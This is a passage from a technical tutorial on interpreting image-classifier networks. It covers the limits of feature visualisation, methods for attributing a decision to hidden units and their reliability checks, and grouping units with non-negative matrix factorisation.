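The method can also mislead readers. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the logit for "school bus", one of the classes that the photograph suppressed most, the picture changed considerably. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana. The researchers therefore propose showing changes only where an attribution method indicates that the original photograph supported the unit. They also warn that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that penalising departures from the photograph may hide misleading cues that the network relies on.

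A simpler check for class images is to have the network classify them. When Görgün and colleagues did this with the Fourier images, the share assigned to the intended class ranged from 16% for DenseNet121 to 60% for ConvNeXt. They also plotted the activations just before ResNet50's output for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, while the Fourier images for all five breeds fell together in one spot away from the photographs. But a class image can be classified as intended and still be obscure to people. ResNet50 classified every image from DeepInversion, another method that matches statistics of natural activations, as intended, whereas CLIP recognised only 30% of them.

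### What the highest and lowest points reveal

Better pictures may pass more of these tests, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit for any method that shows only what activates a unit most and least. The proof treats the unit as a function f that assigns an activation to every image. A perfect feature visualisation would find the images with the highest and lowest activations. The proof concerns how much someone can infer about f for any other image from these two images and their activations.

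Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 illustrate the difficulty:

f(x) = x¹⁰ and g(x) = 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰

The functions f and g both rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so they have the same lowest and highest points. But at x = 0.5, f is about 0.001 and g is about 0.999. If x = 1 stands for the feature image and x = 0.5 for an ordinary photograph, the first unit hardly responds to the photograph, while the second responds almost as strongly as it can. A person who sees only the two extreme images cannot tell which unit is which, so any single prediction they make for x = 0.5 must be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the units.

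Guessing halfway between a unit's lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no rule for predicting activations from these extremes can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any such rule and any pair of extremes, some network with those extremes makes the rule wrong by at least half the range on some input. No such rule is even guaranteed to identify whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

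Additional knowledge about the unit helps only if it is very restrictive:

| Known about the unit, apart from its extremes | Are its other activations predictable? |
|---|---|
| It is part of a neural network, trained or not | No guarantee |
| It consists of straight pieces, or only ever rises or falls | No guarantee |
| It is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards | No guarantee, though the proven minimum error is smaller, a quarter of the range |
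| It cannot be steeper than a known limit | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

The effect of a steepness limit is easy to see for a function that is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If the slope can never exceed 1, the function must be the straight line f(x) = x. If the slope can reach 1.2, the value at x = 0.5 lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which is still a useful prediction. If it can reach 2, that value can be anything from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples indicate that ordinary networks can be very steep in some directions, since a tiny change to the pixels can change the output completely.

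### What a worst-case theorem implies for trained networks

The theorem shows that, without strong assumptions, the image cannot be guaranteed to reflect the unit's normal behaviour. A sharper picture or a better search would not change this, because even the exact maximum doesn't determine how the unit responds to other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the result also applies to a handful of top-activating dataset examples, since two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ at nearby points.

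The theorem shows that for every unit a reader interprets correctly, there is another possible unit that would fool the same reader. It does not show how often training produces such units, so it does not follow that feature images of GoogLeNet usually mislead people. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but whether training on real photographs makes them common or rare is an open problem, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge.

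Experiments with people are therefore compatible with the theorem. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants who saw feature images chose the more strongly activating of two photographs 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The photographs were extreme cases, which makes the task easier than predicting arbitrary activations. People may also have correct expectations about what networks tend to learn, which the theorem does not assume. But they have no way to know in advance for which units those expectations fail.

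According to the theory, units with simpler behaviour should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units that already had human test results. They started a search from photographs that excited each unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction in the first steps. Units with smaller changes tended to be easier for people to interpret (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed almost no correlation (0.02). The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

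Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature images no longer match its behaviour, while barely changing its ImageNet accuracy (from 69.1% to 68.7%). An outside auditor therefore can't safely rely on the images as evidence.

### Activations beyond the natural range

A unit's maximum activation can be much higher than its activation on ordinary inputs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies feature visualisation to a model of the human brain. TRIBE v2 uses the hidden activations of a video network to predict the brain activity that a scanner would record at about 20,000 points of the cortex. Bladon and Bent searched for images that raise the predicted activity of the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other objects. Their objective subtracted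 the average prediction for the rest of the cortex, because images optimised only to maximise one region's predicted activity tended to raise that of many others too.

The images contained eyes, the ridge of a nose and the outlines of mouths, so they agreed with what neuroscientists know about the region. The predicted activity was much higher than for an actual face:

| Picture | Predicted activity of the face area |
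|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | +0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | +0.080 |
| Optimised image | +0.339 |

The optimised image drove the model about four times as strongly as the photograph. Bladon and Bent interpret it as a super-stimulus, a pattern that exceeds anything in natural images. However, they compared it with only one photograph and one drawing, and a search through thousands of portraits might find stronger images. The values are also predictions by TRIBE v2, so nobody knows whether the image would have this effect on a brain. Still, the result shows how an image can depict the right subject but exaggerate it far beyond an ordinary example. The unit's response to such an extreme image may depend partly on patterns that play no role in photographs. A colour version reached almost the same value, 0.343, with a fine tinted texture over the face, which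 Bladon and Bent attribute to adversarial patterns.

Activation was also a poor guide to clarity, as the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent advise choosing an image by inspecting several runs. This makes a display easier to read, but it also favours images that match what the researcher expects. In their main figure, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face images with the clearest face the method had produced, and said so in the caption. An image can also produce a higher prediction for another unit than for the one it was made for. The image made for V3, an early visual area, produced a prediction of 0.179 for V3 and 0.251 for the neighbouring area V4.

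### A procedure for checking one unit

These results suggest the following order of work, from the cheapest check to the most demanding.

1. Pass the finished image through the network without random shifts and compare the unit's activation with its activations for photographs. A value far above the strongest photograph means that the image lies outside the unit's normal range. A value far below it means that the image probably lacks something important.
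2. See what else the image excites. The network should assign a class image to its own class, and the image of a hidden unit should not excite a similar unit more strongly.
3. Sort photographs by activation and look at strong, moderate and weak examples. If they fall into unrelated groups, treat the unit as polysemantic and make an image for each group.
4. Repeat the search from several starting points and with a diversity term. Keep all the results, including the unrecognisable ones.
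5. Compare the image with photographs layer by layer and rescale the result as Geirhos and colleagues did. For a hidden unit, photographs that excite it strongly can take the place of a class, but no study here establishes what score would be good enough.
6. Write down what the image suggests and test it on new photographs. For the supposed cow detector, a cow on a beach and an empty meadow would separate the animal from the grass.

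Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature images for exploration, not confirmation, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples. A feature image of a drooping ear is a good reason to suspect that a unit detects floppy ears, but confirming this requires measuring how the unit responds to photographs with and without floppy ears.

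## How to measure what contributed to a decision, and how far to trust the measure

A photograph can activate a unit that has no influence on the network's decision. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. The grass may account for much of a layer's activity even if the network does not need it to recognise the dog. A display based only on activations would show the grass detector prominently.

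### Activation times gradient

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses one simple measure of attribution throughout. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the class logit with respect to that activation:

R[x, y, z] = A[x, y, z] · ∂S(c)/∂A[x, y, z]

Suppose a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 3, and the Labrador logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The neuron's attribution is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which estimates how far the logit would fall if the activation were 0. This estimate assumes that the logit changes at the same rate all the way from 3 down to 0, but the gradient gives only the rate at 3.

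Computing the attributions of all neurons in all hidden layers takes only one forward pass, which computes the output for the photograph, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each additional class requires another backward pass. To explain why the network preferred one class to another, one can subtract the second class's attributions from the first's. If the ear neuron contributes 1.5 to "Labrador retriever" and 1.3 to "beagle", it contributes only 0.2 to the difference between them.

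### Adding up over channels or positions

A layer such as mixed4d has too many neurons to show one by one, so a display has to add up their attributions. Spatial attribution adds up all channels at one position, and channel attribution adds up all positions for one channel. A layer with two channels and two positions, say position 1 on the puppy and position 2 on the kitten, is enough to show what each sum hides.

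| Position | Channel | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ear | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | Fur | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Ear | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Fur | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The spatial attribution is 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 at position 1 and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 at position 2. A heatmap would show that the first position supported the class and the second counted slightly against it, but not which detector was responsible. The channel attribution is 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 for ear and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for fur. Fur mattered at both positions, but its channel attribution is zero because the two effects cancel.

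The same channel can have different gradients at different positions because later layers combine each position with its neighbours, so fur beside a dog's ear may support a different conclusion from fur beside a cat's eye. Spatial sums can also cancel out when two detectors at one position push the logit in opposite directions. Adding up positive and negative attributions separately prevents this. In the example, fur would then have totals of +0.2 and −0.2 instead of 0.

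### Attribution between hidden layers

The same calculation can measure how much a neuron contributes to one in a later layer if the logit S(c) is replaced with the later neuron's activation. Suppose a curve detector in mixed4a has an activation of 2, and each additional unit raises the ear neuron's activation by 0.3. The curve detector then contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the ear neuron's activation of 3. The Labrador logit's gradient with respect to the ear neuron is 0.5, so the curve detector contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the logit through this neuron.

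The 2018 displays use such calculations for both kinds of sum. A user can select a channel to see which earlier channels contributed most to it and which later channels it supported most.

### Corrections for max pooling and checkerboard noise

For spatial attribution, the 2018 researchers did not use the network's exact gradient. GoogLeNet's pooling layers keep only the largest activation in each small window, so the exact gradient gives that activation all the credit. If a window contains the activations 4, 3 and 1 and the gradient from the next layer is 0.8, the largest activation gets an attribution of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and the others get 0. Which activation is largest can change from one position to the next, and this makes the map noisy.

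Their first correction divides the gradient in proportion to the activations. The three neurons receive gradients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and their attributions are 1.6, 0.9 and 0.1. This gives some credit to the second-largest activation, which would have determined the pooled value if the largest had been absent. But the total attribution falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and the result no longer describes the effect of a small change, since slightly increasing the second activation from 3 would not have changed the pooled value.

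The second correction cancels the gradient's checkerboard pattern, which can also spoil feature images. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) traced similar noise in hidden-layer gradients to convolutions that shrink the grid. Its methods reduced the noise in ImageNet classifiers and in models that detect tumours in tissue scans.

The 2018 researchers said they made the corrections to stop noise from dominating their demonstrations. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a smooth map is not necessarily more accurate, so anyone who relies on it should also look at the uncorrected version.

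### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

*Building Bridges, Not Walls* (2025) argues that attribution to inputs, training data and parts of a model relies largely on the same few techniques: changing something and measuring the effect, computing gradients, and approximating the model with a linear function. The alternatives to the 2018 measure differ in how they use these techniques.

Class activation mapping (CAM) works for networks that, like GoogLeNet, end by averaging each channel over positions and taking a weighted sum of the averages. For each position in the last hidden layer, it multiplies each channel's activation by the channel's weight for the class and sums the products. The gradient of the class logit with respect to each activation is the same weight divided by the number of positions, so activation times gradient produces the same map on a different scale. Both methods are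 exact for these networks because the logit is a linear function of the activations in this layer.

Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks with other endings. It first averages the gradient of each channel over all Z positions, and then uses the averages as weights:

α(z) = (1/Z) · Σ ∂S(c)/∂A[x, y, z], summed over all positions

M[x, y] = max(0, Σ α(z) · A[x, y, z]), summed over all channels

In the ear-and-fur example, the average gradient is 0.5 for ear and (0.2 − 0.1)/2 = 0.05 for fur. The map's value is therefore 0.5 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.55 at position 1 and 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 at position 2. The fur at position 2 is evidence against the class, but the map shows it as weak evidence in favour because Grad-CAM uses the positive average gradient instead of the negative gradient at that position.

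CAM methods can be badly wrong about which parts of an image contributed to a decision. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a classifier that could not use the lower part of the image, yet most CAM methods assigned positive scores to that part. Grad-CAM can do this because it multiplies the activation at each position by a gradient averaged over all positions. If the rest of the network does not use a position, the gradient there is 0, but the average can still give that position a positive score.

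HiResCAM leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, as the 2018 article does for spatial attribution. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that the resulting map reflects the locations the network used if the network ends in a single fully connected layer, meaning one weighted sum of all activations. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, and its highlighted areas were often larger and rounder. In one example, Grad-CAM suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed.

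### Integrated gradients

A gradient at a single point can miss a real contribution. Suppose the logit S rises with a detector's activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays constant, so that S = min(a, 1). At a = 3 the gradient is 0, and so is the attribution, although the logit would fall from 1 to 0 without the detector. This problem is called saturation, and *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (2025) still names it as a reason local gradients produce unfaithful attributions.

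Integrated gradients deals with saturation by following the activation from a baseline A₀ to its actual value and averaging the gradient along the way:

IG = (A − A₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(A₀ + t(A − A₀))/∂A dt

In the example, the baseline is 0, and the gradient is 1 during the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 1/3, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the correct drop. The attributions of all inputs also add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

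In exchange, the user must choose a baseline and run a backward pass for each step along the path. The baseline is usually an image, often a black one. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) proposed a version based on blurring, which can also indicate the scale at which the network recognises an object. For hidden layers, the essay *Interpretability* describes a straight path through the activations. It argues that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies five reasonable requirements, including consistent results when the coordinates of the starting layer change. However, the path may pass through states that no photograph would produce, such as a layer with all activations at half their value.

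### Removing a unit

The most direct method is to set a unit's activation to 0, run the rest of the network and measure how far the logit falls. This requires no assumption about how the logit changes between the original activation and 0. It takes one forward pass per unit, so testing every channel in mixed4d takes 528 passes and testing every neuron takes 103,488.

Gradients can estimate the effect of changing an activation with less computation. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses them for experiments that replace activations from one input with those from another. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which estimates the effect of every possible replacement from two forward passes and one backward pass. If the replacement value is 0, the estimated change is −A · ∂S/∂A, the negative of the 2018 measure. Activation times gradient therefore quickly approximates removal,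 and removal can be used to check it.

Removing a unit can understate its contribution when other units detect the same feature. Suppose the logit depends on the larger of two ear detectors' activations, which are 3 and 2.9. Removing the first detector lowers the larger activation by only 0.1, and removing the second has no effect, but removing both lowers it by 3. The measured effect also depends on the value that replaces the activation, and 0 is only one option. If a channel's activation is normally 2, replacing 3 with 2 shows the effect of what was unusual about this photograph, while replacing it with 0 shows the effect of having no such detector.

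| Method | Main assumption | Cost for one photograph and class |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | The logit changes at a constant rate down to 0 | One forward and one backward pass |
| CAM | The network ends in an average and a weighted sum | One forward pass |
| Grad-CAM | One average gradient per channel suits every position | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline and the path are meaningful | One backward pass per step, for example 20 |
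| Removal | 0, or another chosen value, represents absence | One forward pass per unit, plus one for comparison |

### Path dependence

The methods can disagree even when each calculation is correct. For example, a neuron that responds only when two things are both present, such as an ear and fur, might have the output y = ab, where a and b represent the two features. When a = b = 1, the output is 1, and the methods can divide it between a and b in different ways.

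For the product ab, the gradient with respect to a is b, and the gradient with respect to b is a. When both inputs are 1, activation times gradient assigns 1 to each, and the sum is 2, twice the actual output. Integrated gradients raises a and b together from 0 to 1. Both gradients rise evenly from 0 to 1 as well, so they average 0.5, and each input receives 0.5.

A different path raises a to 1 first, while b is still 0. The output stays at 0, so a receives no credit. Raising b to 1 then raises the output from 0 to 1, so b receives all the credit. Raising b first gives all the credit to a instead.

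| Method | Credit for a | Credit for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight path | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a first, then b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| b first, then a | 1 | 0 | 1 |

None of these rows is a mistake. The inputs produce the output together, so any way of dividing it between them relies on a convention that isn't part of the network. Activation times gradient doesn't follow a path, but its sum of 2 results from the same interaction. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests that an interface could show how much an attribution depends on the path.

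Attributions for a linear function such as y = 2a + 3b do not depend on the path. With a baseline of 0, every method in the table assigns 2 to a and 3 to b at a = b = 1. In practice, the effect of path dependence therefore depends on how close to linear the relevant part of the network is.

### A shift of the input that changes nothing

The most basic requirement is that an attribution should not change when nothing relevant about the model has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their first network received pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and built a second network that compensates for the shift. If w is the weights of a first-layer neuron, b₁ its bias (a constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum) and m the shift,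 the new bias is:

b₂ = b₁ − w · m

The two networks have the same weights, activations and output for every digit, with an accuracy of 98.3%. Only the encoding of the pixels differs. The gradient is also the same, so methods that use only the gradient produced identical heatmaps, but multiplying the gradient by the pixel values produced different ones. If the gradient for a pixel is 2, a white pixel has an attribution of 2 before the shift in encoding and 0 after it, while a black pixel's attribution changes from 0 to −2.

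Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros failed in the same way. It passed with a black image as the baseline, because the baseline shifted with the pixels. But when Kindermans and colleagues replaced the uniform shift with a chequered pattern, it failed with every baseline they tested, and the pattern appeared in the heatmaps. They also designed a shift based on a drawing of a cat to produce an attribution of their choice.

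This result is much less damaging to attribution in hidden layers, because the hidden activations and their gradients, and therefore their products, are the same in both networks. Zero also has a natural meaning in GoogLeNet's hidden layers, where it means that a detector did not respond, whereas a pixel's zero point depends on the encoding. But using zero as the baseline still affects the attributions, since a channel's usual activation may be well above 0.

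### Randomised weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the opposite requirement, that an explanation should change if the model changes completely. They took Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, and replaced its learned weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output. After each stage they compared the heatmaps with the originals. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks for digits and pictures of clothing.

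In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images. They did no better than chance on new images, so they had not learned how to tell a 0 from a 7.

| Method | Result when weights or labels were random |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, although one similarity measure showed little change |
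| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back | The map hardly changed with random weights, and remained plausible with random labels |
| Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the two previous methods | The map hardly changed with random weights |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | The outline of the object remained visible, but the signs changed |

The last row is the most instructive for the 2018 displays. With the top layers randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The maps remained similar to the originals when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions, but the rank correlation fell to about 0 almost immediately when they included the signs. The bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the photograph, which contains the bird whether or not the network can recognise it. *Investigating sanity checks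 for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports this explanation, because integrated gradients and similar methods responded to randomisation once the multiplication was removed.

Activation times gradient is also a product, so the same illusion could occur in a hidden layer. Randomising the weights above the layer doesn't change the activations in it, so a position with activations ten times as strong as elsewhere would still tend to have large attributions, positive or negative, and a map of their size would still outline the dog. Grad-CAM's result is encouraging because it too combines hidden activations with gradients, but its maps were close to those of the two guided methods on SSIM, a measure of visual similarity. An outline around the right animal is therefore poor evidence that the attribution is correct. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector,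 which uses no network, can produce a similar picture.

Passing the test proves little on its own. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a 2021 finding by Yona and Greenfeld that the outcome depends on the data distribution, so the test cannot be the sole basis for ranking methods. Researchers still use it as a first filter. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, used it to show that the heatmaps of a new image classifier depended on the learned weights.

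A stricter test uses a model for which the correct answer is partly known. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arranged several images in a grid and gave each image its own classification head, the part of the network that produces the class scores. The other images could not influence that head, so any attribution to them was wrong. They compared methods at different layers, which matters because a method may do well near the output and badly at the pixels. Integrated gradients did well after its maps were smoothed.

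### What an attribution can't reveal about the next change

People often want to know what would happen if something in the photograph were different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods cannot answer this reliably. These methods are complete, as defined above, and linear, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input receives the attribution it would have under its own function alone. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages an input's contribution over many combinations of the other inputs.

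Two models with a single input x show why completeness does not help. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x from there on

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1. A complete method must assign the whole difference to the only input, so the attribution is 1 in both cases. But the gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f and −1 for g, which shows that a small increase in x raises f and lowers g.

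The theorem generalises this example. For almost any behaviour near the current input and any attribution value, some neural network has both. A rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output will rise or fall therefore cannot be guaranteed to do better than random guessing. In the worst case, its specificity and sensitivity, the rates at which it correctly identifies the two alternatives, add up to no more than 1, the same total as a coin toss.

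Like Geirhos and colleagues' theorem about feature images, this is a worst-case result, and attributions could be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications and wine chemistry, and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and examined 20 inputs per network. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range.

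SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images no method was clearly better than chance. The image results are hard to apply to hidden units because the features were single pixels, ten for each test, and changing one pixel slightly is a poor test of whether a network relies on an ear.

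The theorem does not apply directly to activation times gradient, because that method is not complete. For y = ab, its attributions add up to 2ab instead of ab. An active neuron's attribution has the same sign as its gradient, so it correctly predicts whether a sufficiently small increase in the neuron's activation would raise or lower the logit. But a user who asks whether the network would still classify the image as a Labrador without the ear is asking about a large change, for which the prediction may not hold. When attributions are summed over many neurons, the prediction can fail for small changes too, because the sum doesn't show how changing any particular neuron would affect the logit.

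Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. They calculated how many runs it takes to discover that the output depends on a feature. If the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least:

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

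For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five trials give a probability of about 92%. If the network can be a hundred times as steep, reaching 90% takes 575 trials. The number of trials also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. Direct testing is therefore practical for a few well-chosen units but not for a whole image.

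### Are hidden layers on firmer ground than pixels?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* answers such doubts by claiming that path dependence is not a concern between adjacent layers, because the mapping between them is essentially linear. It also claims that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from the pixels, but bases this on the researchers' experience and gives no data.

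The first claim is sound for a single convolution. As long as a neuron stays active, its activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer plus a constant, so the only sensible way to divide it among the inputs is to credit each with its own term in the sum. But some branches of a GoogLeNet module contain two convolutions with a cut-off at zero between them, so attribution from one module to the next is only close to linear.

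Fel, Boutin and colleagues provide the best available evidence for the second claim. They decomposed the activations of ResNet50 into a small number of directions, which they call concepts, and computed the importance of each with eight attribution methods. To test each method, they removed the concepts one at a time, starting with those it ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the class score fell, which should be faster for a better attribution. They also added concepts to an empty layer, and measured how well the importance assigned to randomly chosen concepts predicted the effect of removing them.

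On average, all three measures improved from the earlier blocks of the network to the last one. Fel and colleagues also proved that gradient times activation, integrated gradients, removal and a method based on random masks are optimal by all three measures in the penultimate layer. This is because, as with CAM, the logit is a linear function of this layer, so the path no longer matters and the methods agree on the order of importance.

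This partly supports the 2018 claim. Fel and colleagues compared hidden layers with one another, not with pixels, and they tested extracted directions in ResNet50 rather than single channels in GoogLeNet. Their theorem covers only the last step of the network. Mixed4d has three more modules above it, so it lies between the reliable end of the network and the unreliable beginning. Attribution from the last layer is the most trustworthy, but it leaves out how the network arrived at that layer's features, which layer-to-layer attribution is meant to show.

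Correlated inputs are a problem even for a linear step, though the 2018 article mentions them only as possible "technicalities about correlated inputs". If two channels almost always respond together, training can give most of the weight to either one without changing the output much. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to the model, stable between equally good models, and complete (placing every feature in order) all at once. Its examples are methods for tabular data, such as decision trees, not image networks, but the problem could also arise in GoogLeNet, which has several similar floppy-ear detectors. An attribution may be correct that this copy of the network relied more on one detector than another, but the order could be reversed in a retrained copy, so it is safer to treat such channels as a group.

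### Checks before showing an attribution

The most useful check is to remove the units with the largest attributions and measure the logit again. If the ear detector has an attribution of 1.5, removing it should lower the logit by roughly 1.5, and by more than removing a randomly chosen channel of similar activation would. This takes seconds for the few units that a display shows.

| Check | Warning sign |
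|---|---|
| Remove the top units one at a time, then together | The joint effect differs greatly from the sum of the single effects, so the units interact or back each other up |
| Compute integrated gradients from zero and from the layer's average activations | The leading units change, so the ranking depends on the baseline |
| Repeat the attribution with random weights above the layer, and compare the signed values | The map stays the same, so it mostly reflects the activations |
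| Add up positive and negative attributions separately | A channel or position near zero hides two large effects |
| Compute the attribution for the second most likely class | The same units support both classes, so they do not explain the choice between them |
| Switch off the corrections for pooling and checkerboard noise | The important area moves, so the corrections affect more than the appearance |
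| Alter the photograph, for example by covering the ear, and run the network again | The output does not change as the attribution suggested |

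## How to reduce many units to a few readable groups

Attribution gives every neuron a score, which produces more scores than anyone can read. At one second each, reading the scores of all 103,488 neurons in mixed4d would take almost 29 hours. Adding up the scores within each channel reduces them to 528 totals but loses where each detector mattered, while adding them up at each position leaves 196 totals but loses which detector it was.

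*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presents neuron groups as a better way to divide the activation cube. Each group is a set of activations, spread over channels and positions, that the user sees as one item. Many channels and positions respond together and can be grouped, while others hardly respond and can be left out of an overview.

### Two small tables in place of a large one

The 2018 article forms its groups with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The first step is to flatten the cube into a matrix V with one row for each position and one column for each channel. In mixed4d, V has 196 rows and 528 columns. NMF then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to V:

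V ≈ WH, with W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0

For k groups, H has k rows, each listing how strongly each of the 528 channels contributes to one group. W has k columns, each listing how active one group is at each of the 196 positions. The algorithm minimises the sum of the squared differences between the entries of V and WH.

For example, suppose a layer has four positions and three channels: ear, fur and whiskers. If the rows of H are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the first group combines ear and fur in a two-to-one ratio, and the second contains only whiskers.

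| Position | Group 1 in W | Group 2 in W | Ear in V | Fur in V | Whiskers in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Group 1 is strongest at position 1, and both groups are active at position 4, so groups can overlap. W and H together contain 14 numbers, while V contains only 12, so the factorization saves no space in this example. In mixed4d, each group needs 196 + 528 = 724 numbers. Six groups need 4,344, about 4% of the original 103,488.

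Non-negativity suits GoogLeNet because its activations are never below zero. It also stops one group from cancelling part of another, so each position is a sum of the things detected there. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) reports that the constraint made the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations but apparently more independent and meaningful. The paper bases this on experience and gives no measurements.

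Finding the best factorisation is too hard to do exactly, so programs usually fix W and improve H, then fix H and improve W, until neither changes much. The result can depend on the starting values, and several answers may be equally good. Without position 3 in the example, V would still come out exactly right if the second row of H were (2, 1, 3) instead of (0, 0, 3) and position 4 belonged to that group alone. The display would then show a group for whole faces instead of one for whiskers.

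### A group's map, image and attribution

A group's column of W, arranged as a 14 by 14 grid and laid over the photograph as a heatmap, shows where the group is active. Its row of H gives the weights of the direction used to generate its feature image. For group 1, the search maximises 2 · ear + 1 · fur, which doesn't require both channels to respond. An image with an ear activation of 10 and no fur activation scores 20, while one with activations of 6 and 3, which match the ratio in H, scores only 15. The feature image may therefore show an ear without fur, so it helps to compare its activations with the row of H.

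The attribution of a group is the sum of its members' attributions. At position p, group g contributes:

R[p, g] = W[p, g] · Σ H[g, z] · ∂S(c)/∂V[p, z], summed over all channels z

Suppose the gradients are 0.5 for ear, 0.2 for fur and −0.3 for whiskers at every position. One unit of activity in group 1 contributes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2. The group's activity sums to 4 over the four positions, so its total contribution is 4.8. Group 2 contributes 2 × 3 × (−0.3) = −1.8. The total of 3.0 equals the sum over the individual neurons because WH reproduces V exactly. In a real layer WH only approximates V, so part of the attribution belongs to no group.

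### How many groups, and groups of what?

No formula gives the right number of groups. In the example, a single group would have to show ears and whiskers in the same picture, while a third group would have nothing left to explain and would split or duplicate another. A practical method is to add groups until the error stops falling noticeably or two groups look alike. In mixed4d, 143 groups would need more numbers than the activation cube, and far fewer would be too many for a reader to follow.

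The matrix to factorise depends on what the user wants to know.

| Matrix | User's question |
|---|---|
| Activations | What did the network detect? |
| Gradients | What would change its output? |
| Attributions | What produced the present output? |

The choice of what to factorise matters because squared error gives more weight to large values. Suppose a lawn detector has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, while an ear detector has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 4. Factorising the activations preserves the lawn and may lose the ear. Their attributions are 0.1 and 2, so the lawn is the one that may be lost when those are factorised. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also allows a compromise between the three aims, but its example factorises activations. Gradients and attributions can be negative, but ordinary NMF requires non-negative values. One remedy is to factorise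 the positive and negative parts separately.

### Matching groups in successive layers

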